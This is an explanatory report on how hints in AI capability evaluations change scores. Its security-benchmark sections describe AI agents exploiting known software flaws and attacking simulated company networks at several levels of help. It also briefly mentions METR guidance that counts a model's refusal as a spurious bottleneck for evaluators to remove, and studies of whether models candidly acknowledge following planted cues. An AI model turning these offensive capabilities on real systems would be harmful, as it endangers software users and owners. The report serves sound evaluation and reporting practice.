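# Hints in AI capability evaluations: how they change scores and how to report them

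## What a hint is in a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do a task, such as repairing a program, answering a chemistry question or running a small project. Many evaluations also give the system some help, such as the name of the file to look at, a rough plan or a piece of the answer. Evaluators usually call this help a hint. A hint changes what the score measures, and sometimes it changes the score a great deal.

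*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) reports results for one task with and without hints. In a simulated Cairo, an AI system has two shifts, 7,000 Egyptian pounds and two workers whom it directs by chat, and must deliver as many USB desk lamps as it can, assembled from parts. The version with hints adds a page of notes "left by a previous project manager" to the end of the task text. The notes name the streets where shops sell LED parts, mention that shop staff there know electricians who join wires for a small fee, and warn that earlier managers rejected ready-made stands as too expensive and then lost hours improvising. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per run without the notes and 9.2 with them.

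The low score, 1.0, supports the claim that Sol delivers about one lamp in this simulated city when it has to find suppliers and organise the work by itself. The high score, 9.2, supports the claim that Sol can direct two workers through buying, wiring, assembly and delivery once someone has told it where the parts are and which mistakes to avoid. If a report gave only the high score and didn't mention the notes, readers would credit Sol with working out the plan, which it did in none of its five unhinted runs. If it gave only the low score, they might decide that Sol cannot manage people at all, though the hinted runs are evidence against that. Neither score supports a claim about real workers, since Ahmed and Khalil have no evidence that scores in the simulator predict results outside it.

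The notes also change which model looks better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2.2 lamps without them and 4.6 with them, which puts it ahead of Sol without the notes and far behind with them. This reversal is weak evidence about the two models, because the unhinted difference is small for so few runs (the 95% intervals are 0.0 to 2.6 lamps for Sol and 1.3 to 2.9 for Opus) and Ahmed and Khalil wrote the notes around Sol's mistakes. Still, publishing only one of the two columns would hide the reversal.

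### Basic terms

An *item* is one task or question in a benchmark. Its *success condition* is what the grader checks for, such as whether the tests pass, the number matches, or the lamp lights the page. The *success rate* is the share of runs that meet this condition. Memphis counts lamps instead of using a success rate, but the comparison works the same way. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. A system that solves an item half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and, if its attempts are independent, a pass@5 of about 97%.

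The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and its harness together. *Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a system's best performance through prompts, tools and budget. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that elicitation should reach the level of performance relevant to what the evaluation measures, which need not be the system's best.

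A *hint* is information that the evaluator gives the tested system and that narrows the search for a solution but isn't needed to state the task or its success condition. A *hinted run* is a run of an item with the hint, and an *unhinted run* is the same with only the hint removed. The *hint effect* is the success rate in hinted runs minus the success rate in unhinted runs on the same items. The same subtraction gives 8.2 lamps for Sol on Memphis.

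In AI research, "hint" can also mean a cue such as "a professor thinks the answer is (A)", which may point to a wrong option. Researchers plant such cues to see whether a model follows them and whether it acknowledges doing so in its stated reasoning. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* that three small models shifted towards the suggested option even when the prompt attributed the suggestion to the user's dog. These experiments measure suggestibility and candour rather than capability, and the rest of this report does not use "hint" in that sense.

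### Why the definition leaves out the effect

Research on tutoring has a longer history with hints, and one definition from it goes by effect. Jangra, Mozafari and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Landscape of Hint Generation Research*, quote it from earlier work. Given a question q with the correct answer a, a text h is a hint if

P(a | q, h) − P(a | q) > ε, with ε > 0,

that is, if the learner's chance of answering correctly rises by more than some threshold. Their own version adds that the hint must not contain the answer and must serve what the learner is trying to learn.

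Defining a hint by its effect works badly for evaluations, because nobody knows the effect before the runs are over, and the same kind of text can help on one task and not on another. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a benchmark of AI research tasks, reports runs in which agents received the reference solution as a hint. Scores rose in the two domains that involved designing loss functions and rewards, but fell in the three that involved constructing, filtering and augmenting data, where agents tried to copy the solution exactly and made coding errors. Under a definition by effect, the reference solution would be a hint only in the first two domains. It is simpler to call it a hint in all five and report how it changed scores.

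The rule that a hint must not give the answer also comes from the classroom. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) describes a tutor's hint as something that should keep a learner moving without removing the struggle that produces understanding. An evaluator isn't trying to teach the system, and may well want to know whether it can carry out a solution that someone else has found. When the agents in *InnovatorBench* were given the reference solution, they had to replicate it instead of exploring. Replication is reasonable to measure, provided the score is labeled as replication.

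### Borderline cases

Two checks can classify most text as part of the task statement, elicitation or a hint. The first is whether a competent person could still tell a passing answer from a failing one without the text. If they couldn't, the text is part of the task statement. If they could, the second check is whether the text would change if the item had a different solution. Text that would change is a hint because it carries information about the solution, while advice that would stay the same is elicitation.

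A file path can be either a hint or a necessary part of the task description. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that found an item asking for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests look in one particular place. A system could write a perfect script and still fail, so adding that path repairs the task. In a debugging task, the path of the file that contains the bug is a hint, because the grading does not depend on knowing it beforehand.

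The same rule applies to output formats. The instruction "Give the date as year, month, day" is part of the task if the grader rejects any other format. An answer template with a field called "leap-year correction" is a hint because it reveals the diagnosis. Hints often enter evaluations by accident in this way.

The Memphis task asks for lamps that hold the light "in a useful position over a desk", but the grader requires the light to cover a whole A4 sheet, typically from about 20 cm up. According to the notes, bottles and folded paper "did not pass inspection". In two of its five unhinted runs, Sol mounted its lights on water bottles, which left them too low to count. Part of the hint effect may therefore come from clarifying the success condition rather than from helping with the solution.

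General advice such as "check your work" is elicitation, although some authors call it a hint. The hints in *Memento No More* (2025) include printing the final answer before finishing, to check its value and format, and using one tool per step. Advice gets harder to classify when its author chose it with the items' pitfalls in mind. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a study of agents on household-style tasks, the researchers wanted to prevent an error they had already found, and appended "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements" to the prompt. The wording would fit almost any task, but the reason for choosing it came from these ones. (It hardly mattered: success changed by between −2.8% and +5.2% across six models.)

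*Sanzaru* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. In this benchmark, three agents have to coordinate to solve a puzzle, and the "hints" describe only how communication between the agents is structured, not the puzzle itself. The benchmark's declared subject is how agents form a communication protocol. If it tests whether they can work out that protocol, "hint" is the right word, because describing the communication structure narrows the search. Otherwise, the description would seem to be part of the task statement.

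Papers disagree on whether worked examples count as hints. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) uses "hints" for solved examples in the prompt, each with its answer and the function that produces it. *Give me a hint* (2024) treats worked examples as an alternative to hints. An example is a hint if it demonstrates the method the test item needs, and elicitation if it only shows what an answer should look like. An example in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* is a hint because it explains that a mug that must end up heated and on the table has to be heated first. Adding this to the general advice raised one Qwen-based agent's score from 41.7% to 58.3%, though another model's fell from 89.7% to 85.3%. These papers give no formula for how similar an example can be to the test item before it counts as a hint, so that is a matter of judgement.

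Tools are part of the harness when every item comes with the same ones. A tool that the evaluator picked for one item can be a hint. For example, a calendar library that is provided only when the bug concerns dates points to the bug.

Feedback after a failed attempt is part of the task if anyone doing the work would see it, and a hint if it comes from someone who has read the solution. In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), agents try to reproduce known software flaws, and after each try they see the program's exit code and output and may try again. That feedback is part of the task. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), which describes a method of training models on problems they fail, puts feedback on the failed attempt at the lowest of its five hint levels. From the next level up, the hint's writer also has the reference solution. A bare "wrong, try again" from the real grader is closer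 to an extra attempt and should be counted in the k of pass@k.

CyberGym also shows that what counts as a hint depends on the task. In its main setting, the agent gets a description of the flaw, including its approximate location, type and root cause. An agent asked to reproduce a particular flaw needs some description to know which flaw is meant, though the root cause is arguably more than it needs for that. If the task were to find any flaw in the program, the same description would be a large hint. CyberGym has several levels of help, one of which withholds the description. An evaluator therefore has to decide what claim the score will support before deciding what counts as a hint.

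### Kinds of hint

Suppose an item reads: "This program counts the days between two dates. For some dates the count is wrong. Correct it so that the count is right for any two dates from 1800 to 2100." The system has to find that the program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, so it wrongly includes 29 February 1900. Hints for this item can supply very different kinds of information.

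| What the hint supplies | Invented example | What the system still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | "The fault is in `helpers.py`." | Recognise the fault and correct it |
| What kind of problem it is | "The program gets some leap years wrong." | Find the place and know the full rule |
| The order of steps | "Find two dates with a wrong count, shrink the span until one day is left, then correct the rule behind that day." | Carry out every step |
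| Guiding sub-questions | "How many days did February have in 1900? In 2000? What does the program assume?" | Answer them and turn the answers into a rule |
| Partial solution code | `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or ...)` | Complete the condition and put it in the right place |
| The final answer | `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | Insert it without breaking anything else |

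Existing schemes mostly sort hints by how much they reveal. *Solving Machine Learning Problems* (2021) ranges from naming a question's topic, through partial solutions, to full ones. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has three levels: the key concept, the method or some intermediate steps, and substantial guidance that stops short of the answer. The prompt in *Automatic Generation of Question Hints for Mathematics Problems using Large Language Models* (2024) instead specifies the form, requiring every hint to be a question. Sorting hints by what they supply is more useful to an evaluator because it identifies the part of the work that the score no longer measures.

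Some hints give away more than they appear to. Jangra and colleagues reproduce an example from a tutoring system. A student's program should recognise weekend days, but it compares the input with "saturday" in lower case, and the hint is to replace "saturday" with "Saturday". This hint is partial solution code because it supplies one of the two corrections, leaving the student to notice that "sunday" needs the same change.

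The kinds of hint in the table can't be ranked by how much they help, because that depends on the task. Naming the faulty file doesn't help in a program with one file, but in a codebase of thousands, finding that file may be most of the work. To speak of *hint levels*, an evaluator needs a series of conditions that give increasing information about the same item. This is easiest to arrange when each condition includes everything in the previous one. Hints written for real tasks also tend to mix kinds. The Memphis notes give locations, a partial design (12-volt lights on a step-up cable), advice on what to start first, and a list of other managers' errors. Ahmed and Khalil believe that the help with stands mattered most, but they tested the page only as a whole, so the 8.2 lamps can only be attributed to the whole page.

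## Deciding whether an evaluation should give hints

Whether an evaluation should give hints depends on the claim its score is meant to support. An evaluator who wants to know if a system can do a whole task alone should keep hints out of the scored runs. Hints are a good way to find out which step stops a system, and they sometimes help show which of two systems is better. If a system's future users will already have some of the information, the evaluation should provide that part.

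### Can the system do the whole task alone?

Success with a hint shows only that the system can do the part of the task that the hint leaves to it. Failure with a hint is more informative, because a system that fails when given the plan will rarely succeed without it. There are exceptions, such as the data tasks in *InnovatorBench*, where agents did worse with the reference solution than without it.

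*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes first running the agent with no help from a user. If the agent reaches a set threshold on all the main tasks, it gets the highest autonomy level. Otherwise, the user becomes more involved with each round until the agent passes, and the evaluator determines the autonomy level from a log of what the user did. This shows how much help the agent needed, which is more useful than knowing only that it passed. But each round also gives the agent another attempt, so some of the apparent benefit of help may be luck. Evaluators could measure how much by running the agent without help as many times as they run it with help.

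### Which step stops it?

A score of zero doesn't show where the system went wrong. If the score rises when a hint supplies one step, that step was at least part of the problem.

*The Agent's First Day* (2026) used hints this way on simulated workplace tasks. The researchers suspected that agents failed the hard tasks because they explored poorly and made little use of past experience. They hand-wrote tiers of hints that made the planning progressively simpler, and GPT-4o's average score on a subset of hard tasks rose from 0.24 to 0.83. Evidently GPT-4o could carry out most of the work once it had the plan. The result doesn't distinguish between the two suspected weaknesses, though, because a ready-made plan bypasses both.

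Reading what the system did in its unhinted runs can further narrow down the possible reasons for a failure. In the Memphis lamp task, Ahmed and Khalil found that Sol turned down folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with its budget. Giving Sol only the hint "judge prices against the whole budget" would test that explanation directly, which Ahmed and Khalil's full page of notes can't do.

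In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) try to separate what a model "does not think to" do from what it cannot do. Their agents measure the thermal properties of a simulated material by designing heating experiments and fitting a simulator to the data. For each property, the agents report a range that they are 95% sure contains the true value. In the hardest tasks, the simulator lacks some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value in 94% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5's did in 62%.

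The researchers then added one of three paragraphs to the prompts of Opus 5.5 and two smaller Claude models. The first described good scientific practice in general and helped only Opus, slightly. The second warned that the ranges assume a correct simulator and should be wider. It changed nothing, so the models weren't simply reluctant to admit uncertainty. The third described Astra's strategy, which was to find conditions in which the simulator is accurate and base the estimates on data from those conditions. With this paragraph, the models' scores for accuracy and precision improved by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but the share of ranges containing the true value rose by at most 7 percentage points.

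The breakdown by type of missing physics is more useful than the average. With the strategy paragraph, at least the two larger models solved the tasks in which conductivity changes with temperature, because heating the sample gently is enough in those tasks. The paragraph didn't help with the glued joint, where the agent has to reason about temperatures at different depths. So the obstacle in the conductivity tasks was not thinking of the strategy, but the glued-joint tasks had some other obstacle.

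A hint that fails to raise the score shows only that this particular help didn't remove the obstacle, not that Opus cannot do the remaining tasks. At a higher reasoning setting and with no hint, its ranges contained the truth in 97% of cases, though it wrote about 13 times as much text.

### Which of two systems is better?

The main argument for giving hints is the floor effect. When nearly every system scores close to zero, the few successes are largely luck, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Suppose one system has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 items and another has a 4% chance. The weaker system will tie or beat the stronger one in roughly one comparison out of four. If hints raised those chances to 40% and 60%, it would do so in fewer than one out of a hundred.

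Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) tried this remedy in *Graders should cheat*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each step-by-step solution by human experts into three hints that build towards the answer without stating it. Models then received zero to three hints on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, and MATH-Adv, a set of mathematics problems that both Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved less than 10% of the time. Each model answered every problem eight times.

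Accuracy on MATH-Adv rose from almost 0% without hints to about 80% with all three. Flash and Pro were hard to tell apart without hints because their 95% confidence intervals largely overlapped. Their scores separated clearly with one or two hints and nearly converged again with three. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern when other models wrote the hints and when they varied the number of hints, but they don't give a single figure for how much hints increased the separation. At least on MATH-Adv, the models overlapped without hints partly because the researchers chose problems that both models had failed.

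Another of their experiments gives a rough estimate of how much hints help to separate models. On 148 Olympiad-level problems from a benchmark called MathOdyssey, a grader model compared the answers of eight models with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best and worst win rates were 20 percentage points apart without hints, 23 with one hint, 25 with two and 21 with three. The improvement is small, probably because the floor matters less in this kind of comparison, since a grader can prefer the better of two wrong answers.

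The grader also had the expert solution, which Zhou and colleagues call "privileged information". The tested system never sees it, so it is not a hint. With it, the best grader's correlation with human experts rose by 0.37, to 0.71, compared with 0.60 for a program that checked only the final answer. An evaluator could therefore try finer grading before giving hints when all the scores are zero.

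Hints also changed how the models ranked. In the MathOdyssey comparison, an older version of GPT-4 came second of eight models without hints and seventh with three hints. In the accuracy tests, GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini Pro without hints, but as hints were added, even the smaller Gemini Flash overtook it, eventually by more than 30 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the Gemini models make better use of hints. On MATH-Adv, GPT-4o's strong score without hints may come partly from how the problems were selected, which disadvantaged Gemini but not GPT-4o. Either way, a ranking with hints shows which system is better at finishing a partly solved problem, which may not be the system that is better at solving it from scratch.

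Too much help creates the opposite problem, a ceiling. *DetourBench* (2026) compared four models on 40 problems with and without a one-sentence signpost. Pass rates were above 70% on 32 problems with the signpost and on 13 without it, so the unhinted version leaves more room to tell current models apart. An evaluator who wants a ranking should first check whether the unhinted scores are at the floor, then choose a hint level before seeing which system it favours.

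### What could a user who already has some information achieve with it?

People often know part of the answer when they ask an AI system for help. Someone who reports a bug usually knows which screen it appears on, and a security engineer who wants to reproduce a known flaw has a description of it, as agents do in CyberGym. An evaluation that omits this information is harder than the real job and understates what the user and the system can do together. This is a good reason to give hints, provided they contain only what such a user would have.

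That condition is easy to break. The Memphis notes contain much of what Seb, the AI agent whose real attempt at the job inspired the task, had to find out for itself. Sol's hinted score is therefore a fair estimate for someone who has seen the project attempted before, but much too high for a first-time customer who wants lamps. Evaluators can guard against this by basing the hint on records of what users write in their requests, instead of working backwards from the solution.

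Even a well-informed user may not mention everything at the start. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) makes the missing information available on request. Each of its programming and database tasks lacks three to five independent pieces of information, and the agent must ask a separate, targeted question to get each one. This tests whether the agent notices that something is missing. If the prompt included this information as a hint, the agent would get answers to questions it might never have asked, and its score would overstate what it achieves with a user who helps only when asked.

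### Two objections to hints

One objection to giving hints is that readers will mistake a hinted success for independent ability. Labeling the score and publishing the unhinted one beside it addresses this for people who read the report, but headline scores are often quoted without their labels. If only one number is likely to be quoted, it should be the unhinted one, unless the evaluation is explicitly about informed users.

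The other objection is that the hint's author already knows the solution, and often knows how the system failed too. The author can therefore steer the system around its mistakes, and the hint effect then reflects the author's skill as much as the system's ability. Weston and colleagues faced this problem because they wrote their strategy paragraph after studying Astra's behaviour on the test tasks. They kept the paragraph, committed publicly to one main outcome measure, and only then generated new tasks. The three Claude models improved by factors of 2.2, 1.7 and 1.7, close to the original results. This shows that the hint works on tasks its authors hadn't seen when they wrote it, but it may still suit only this benchmark, since the new tasks came from the same generator and contain the same kinds of trap.

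### METR's "spurious" and "real" bottlenecks

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomous abilities, published guidelines on an early version of this question, whether an evaluator may remove the obstacle when a system gets stuck during a test. METR wanted scores to reflect what a model could do after moderate further work on its training, prompts and tools, because someone who stole the model or a determined user might do that work.

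In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to sort failures by how easy they are to fix. A "spurious" bottleneck has an easy fix that would work on practically any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, and not knowing today's date. Evaluators should remove these even during the final test, by repairing the fault and rerunning, by patching the run and continuing, or by counting the run as a success. A "real" bottleneck has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to overcome these on a separate set of development tasks and count any that remain as failures in the final test. METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task might hurt performance on others, and lets evaluators treat these as either spurious or real.

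A gap caused by missing hints can be spurious or real. If a model lacks a few facts or pieces of advice that would help on every task, the gap is spurious, and the evaluator can add the text to every prompt. If it lacks facts or advice specific to particular tasks, the gap is real. So when an agent fails the date-counting task because it doesn't know the rule for century years, telling it the rule is not a legitimate fix. This is essentially the difference between elicitation and hints. METR makes an exception for information that human testers used without noticing and the agent couldn't access, which it classes as a bug in the task.

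The rule also lets evaluators decide, while working on the development tasks, to "patch over" a real failure both there and in the final test. The score then estimates what the system could do if that obstacle disappeared. This makes sense when the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but the score can't support a claim that the system works without help. METR warns that its method may overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious. It also describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and when it wrote them it had not tested whether its types of failure behave as expected.

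METR released this material as a "beta", version 0.1, and hoped to improve it in numbered versions. The list of updates on its website, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes no revised guidelines, though they could be elsewhere on the site.

METR's later practice is more cautious. In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calls failures "spurious" when the task is ambiguous or assumes tools the agent doesn't have. Excluding seven such tasks raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR kept the lower figure as its main result, gave the higher one as a check, and called the procedure "highly biased" because it had investigated only failed runs. Giving hints only on the items a system has failed has the same bias, since lucky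 successes stay in the score while failures are retried.

### Decision table

| What the evaluator wants to know | Use hints? | What a hinted score can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the system do the whole task alone? | Not in the scored runs | Whether the system can do the rest of the task | That it would have found the hinted part itself |
| Which step stops it? | Yes, one step at a time, beside unhinted runs | Whether help with that step removes the obstacle | That the system can never do a step if the hint fails |
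| Which of two systems is better? | Only if unhinted scores are near zero and finer grading doesn't help | Which system does better with that amount of help | Which system is better without help |
| What could an informed user achieve with it? | Yes, limited to what that user would have | What the system achieves when it has that information from the start | What a less informed user would achieve, or whether the system would ask for what it lacks |

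## How much help to give, and what it did in security benchmarks

Security researchers vary the amount of help in their benchmarks more systematically than most researchers do, because real security work starts from different amounts of information. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has only the program. Once the maintainers know about the flaw, they usually publish a description and a correction to the code, called a *patch*, and comparing the old and new code shows roughly where the problem was. A flaw is a *zero-day* while the maintainers don't know about it, and a *one-day* once it is public but many users haven't installed the patch. A benchmark can recreate these situations for the same flaw by changing how much of this material the agent gets.

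### What the levels contain

CyberGym has four levels of help. At level 0 the agent gets only the program's code. Level 1, the main setting, adds the description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. Level 2 adds the trace of a crash caused by the flaw, with the functions, files and line numbers involved. Level 3 adds the patch and the corrected program. This last hint helps a great deal, since a typical patch changes seven lines in one file, while a typical program in the benchmark has over 1,000 files and nearly 390,000 lines.

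Even so, level 3 is realistic. Wang and colleagues note that attackers routinely study patches to attack systems that don't have them yet. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI system could help such an attacker should therefore provide the patch. Level 0 tests whether the system can find unknown flaws, and level 1 tests whether it can work from a public report.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 flaws in 25 software systems. Each flaw earned its finder a reward, or "bounty", between $10 and $30,485. The agent gets no information about the flaw, its general class, the class plus the title of the original report, or the whole report. For example, one flaw lets a user of a web platform delete other people's projects. Its class is "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", which could apply to almost any part of the platform. The title mentions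 deleting projects, so it points to one function. The full report adds the file, the line numbers and the steps to reproduce the problem.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has separate hint levels for two kinds of task. The first is finding and exploiting 110 flaws in 15 web applications. At level 0 the agent gets only the application's address. Level 1 adds which pages contain flaws, and level 2 adds the type of each flaw. The second is taking control of as many machines as possible in eight simulated company networks, starting from an entry point. At the lowest level the agent gets only the entry point's address, at the next a map of the network, and at the highest a list of specific weaknesses.

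The same level number therefore means different things in different benchmarks. CyberGym's level 1 gives the approximate location, type and cause of a flaw. In AgentCyberRange's web tasks, level 1 gives only the location. BountyBench starts with the type instead. If a report gives only "level 1" or "with moderate hints", readers can't tell what the agent still had to find.

### What a description is worth

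*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) found one of the largest published hint effects. It tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the published description of the flaw and one (7%) when it didn't. With so few flaws, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but chance can't explain a difference of 12 flaws.

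The effect in CyberGym was much smaller. With the open-source harness OpenHands, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the 1,507 flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, a hint effect of about 6 percentage points. The description helps the agent find the flaw, but the agent must then build an input that triggers it, and many runs seem to have failed at that step. Success was highest when the reference input was shorter than 10 bytes and only around 10% when it was longer than 100 bytes, as it is for two thirds of the tasks. The crash trace and the patch raised GPT-4.1's score well above its level 1 result, so more precise information helped with the remaining work.

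Part of the 6-point effect may come from clarifying the task. At level 0, agents can look for any flaw, but the score counts only the intended one. Across all their tests, Wang and colleagues counted 759 inputs that still crashed the program after the patch, so these inputs had triggered something other than the intended flaw. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 searched the current versions of 431 projects under level 0 conditions, they found 7 and 22 previously unknown flaws respectively. Some attempts scored as failures at level 0 may therefore have found real flaws that the grader could not count.

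The effect also looks smaller on recent flaws. Of the 142 that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the model reproduced 5 at level 0 and 8 at level 1, a gain of 2 percentage points. Descriptions might help more when a model has seen the project's later history in training, but three extra successes are too few to show this, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between older and newer flaws at level 1.

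The level 1 score also doesn't show how agents would do with the descriptions that people usually get. GPT-4.1 wrote each description from the message that accompanied the patch, and the benchmark leaves out flaws whose messages were too vague. Level 1 therefore shows the value of a reasonably good description. Real reports are often worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, bounty reports are often unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

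### The weakness class in BountyBench

BountyBench tests a much smaller hint, the name of the flaw's general class. The eight agents in the study found flaws worth a total of $9,700 without any information and $18,705 when given the class.

It is hard to tell from these dollar figures whether ability doubled. The $9,700 is the sum of the eight agents' separate totals, so a flaw that three agents found counts three times. That total comes from only 13 successes out of 320 combinations of agent and flaw. Because some rewards are thousands of times larger than others, one or two extra successes on high-reward flaws could account for most of the increase. The number of flaws found at each level would measure the hint effect better, with the dollar value beside it for readers who care about economic impact.

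Zhang and colleagues argue that this hint saves computing time rather than supplying knowledge the user couldn't get otherwise. There are fewer than 1,000 weakness classes, so someone who doesn't know the right one could run the agent once with each. The argument works only if the user can do that many runs and can tell the few real finds from the many false ones. It wouldn't work if the hint were the full report, because nobody can list all possible reports and try each of them.

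The difference between BountyBench's lowest and highest levels of help is much larger. Agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 12.5% in *Detect*, where they have no information about the flaw, and from 32.5% to 67.5% in *Exploit*, where they have the full report. Every agent did better in *Exploit*, by 27.5 to 62.5 percentage points.

These differences combine the effect of the hints with the effect of the tasks' different success conditions. In Detect, an agent can succeed with any of the flaws that the benchmark lists for that version of the software. In Exploit, it has to demonstrate one particular flaw and pass a specific check, such as whether a specified project has been deleted, which makes the task harder. But the agent in Exploit can also see the check and test its work against it, which makes the task easier. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

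To measure the effect of the report alone, an evaluator would have to keep the success condition fixed, for example by running Exploit with the check but without the report. Comparing agents given no information with agents given the weakness class is closer to a proper comparison, because both do the Detect task.

### Which level removes the obstacle?

AgentCyberRange tests more recent models and makes a cleaner comparison, since agents have the same step limits and the same kind of grading at every hint level. The best of the six systems was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the company's programming harness. In the web applications, it exploited 16.1% of the flaws without hints and 33.0% with them. In the company networks, its success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3% at the highest hint level.

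In the web tasks, most of the benefit came from telling agents which pages contained flaws, which raised one system's score by 21.8 points. Also telling them the type of flaw brought smaller, less consistent gains. Finding the right page was therefore the bottleneck for most agents, and their runs without hints support this. In those runs, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the start page, but only 11% of those six away. Liu and colleagues also read through failed runs and found that agents tended to stay on common pages and miss those deep inside the application.

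Location helped less in the company networks. Several agents gained little from the map, while the list of specific weaknesses brought clearer improvements. The map showed which machines existed, but only 43 of the 156 were on the intended route and the rest were decoys, so the agent still had to work out which machines were worth attacking and how to get from one to the next.

Small differences between hint levels mean little, because scores vary a lot from run to run. GPT-5.5 exploited 19.1% of the web flaws in a single unhinted attempt, but its average over three attempts was 16.1%. Of the 31 flaws it found in at least one attempt, it found only 17 in more than one. The 17-point effect of hints on its web score is much larger than this variation, but a change of two or three points between levels could easily be noise.

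Like CyberGym's level 0, the web benchmark gives no credit in its main score for real flaws that aren't on its list. Agents found several of these, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. The list of pages in level 1 steers agents towards the flaws that count instead.

OpenAI has used a similar series of conditions. Its system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, introduced a "cyber range", a simulated network in which a model has to carry out an operation from start to finish. In the "Normal" condition, the model had only its goal and a way into the network. "With Hints" added a rough plan, and "With Solver Code" added part of a working solution. Hints helped the models reach more intermediate milestones, but the models completed the operation only with solver code.

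The rough plan therefore removed some obstacles but not the last one, which had more to do with carrying out the plan than with thinking of it. In the Memphis lamp task, by contrast, a page of notes was enough for Sol to go from one lamp to nine. The rough plan would have seemed useless if OpenAI had reported only whether the models finished.

### Guiding questions in Cybench

Hints can also be questions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) consists of 40 tasks from professional security competitions, in each of which the agent has to find a secret piece of text called a flag. In the unguided mode, the agent gets only the task, while in the guided mode it answers a series of questions that lead towards the solution, such as "Which file contains the account credentials?" The last question always asks for the flag, so evaluators can compare the two modes by how often the agent finds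 it.

When questions are asked in sequence, later ones can reveal the answers to earlier ones, even if the evaluator never states them as answers. In one task, GPT-4o answered wrongly when asked which file contained a certain flaw. The next question included the file's name. GPT-4o answered that question and all the later ones correctly, and so solved the task.

The table shows results for single attempts. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points.

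| Model | Unguided | Guided | Difference in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | +2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | +1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% | 15.0% | +3 |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 7.5% | 5.0% | −1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 5.0% | 7.5% | +1 |

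Across all eight models, guidance raised the number of successes from 31 to 35 out of 320. Four models scored higher with guidance, one scored the same, and three scored lower, each by only one task. Even the doubling of Llama 3.1 405B's score is weak evidence that guidance helped. If guidance had no effect and the model's result changed on just three tasks, all three changes would go in the same direction one time in four.

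The two modes also had different step limits. Unguided agents had 15 steps for the whole task, while guided agents had 5 steps for each question. On a task with five questions, a guided agent could take 25 steps, but only 5 of them on the final question. It could therefore do better because it had more steps overall, or worse because it ran out at the end. The scores don't separate these effects from the effect of the questions.

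Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each task, in four versions of the harness, and counted the best attempt. Guided scores were at least as high as unguided ones in all eight combinations of model and harness, with gains of up to 10 points. In the standard harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% in both modes, so its slightly lower guided score in the single-attempt test was probably due to chance.

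Guided agents also solved some harder tasks, a change that an average over 40 tasks can hide. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With guidance and three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken the fastest team 2 hours and 3 minutes.

The questions also allow finer grading, because the share answered correctly shows progress that the final result misses. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but found the flag in only 10% of tasks. The share is still a hinted measure, because the model needed the questions to make that progress.

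### Hints compared with retries and longer reasoning

Extra attempts, like hints, can double a score. In AgentCyberRange's company networks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 43.9% of targets in at least one of three unhinted attempts, close to its average of 46.3% with the most detailed hints. In the web applications, it reached 28.2% with three unhinted attempts and averaged 33.0% with hints. For this system, detailed hints raised the score only slightly more than two extra attempts did.

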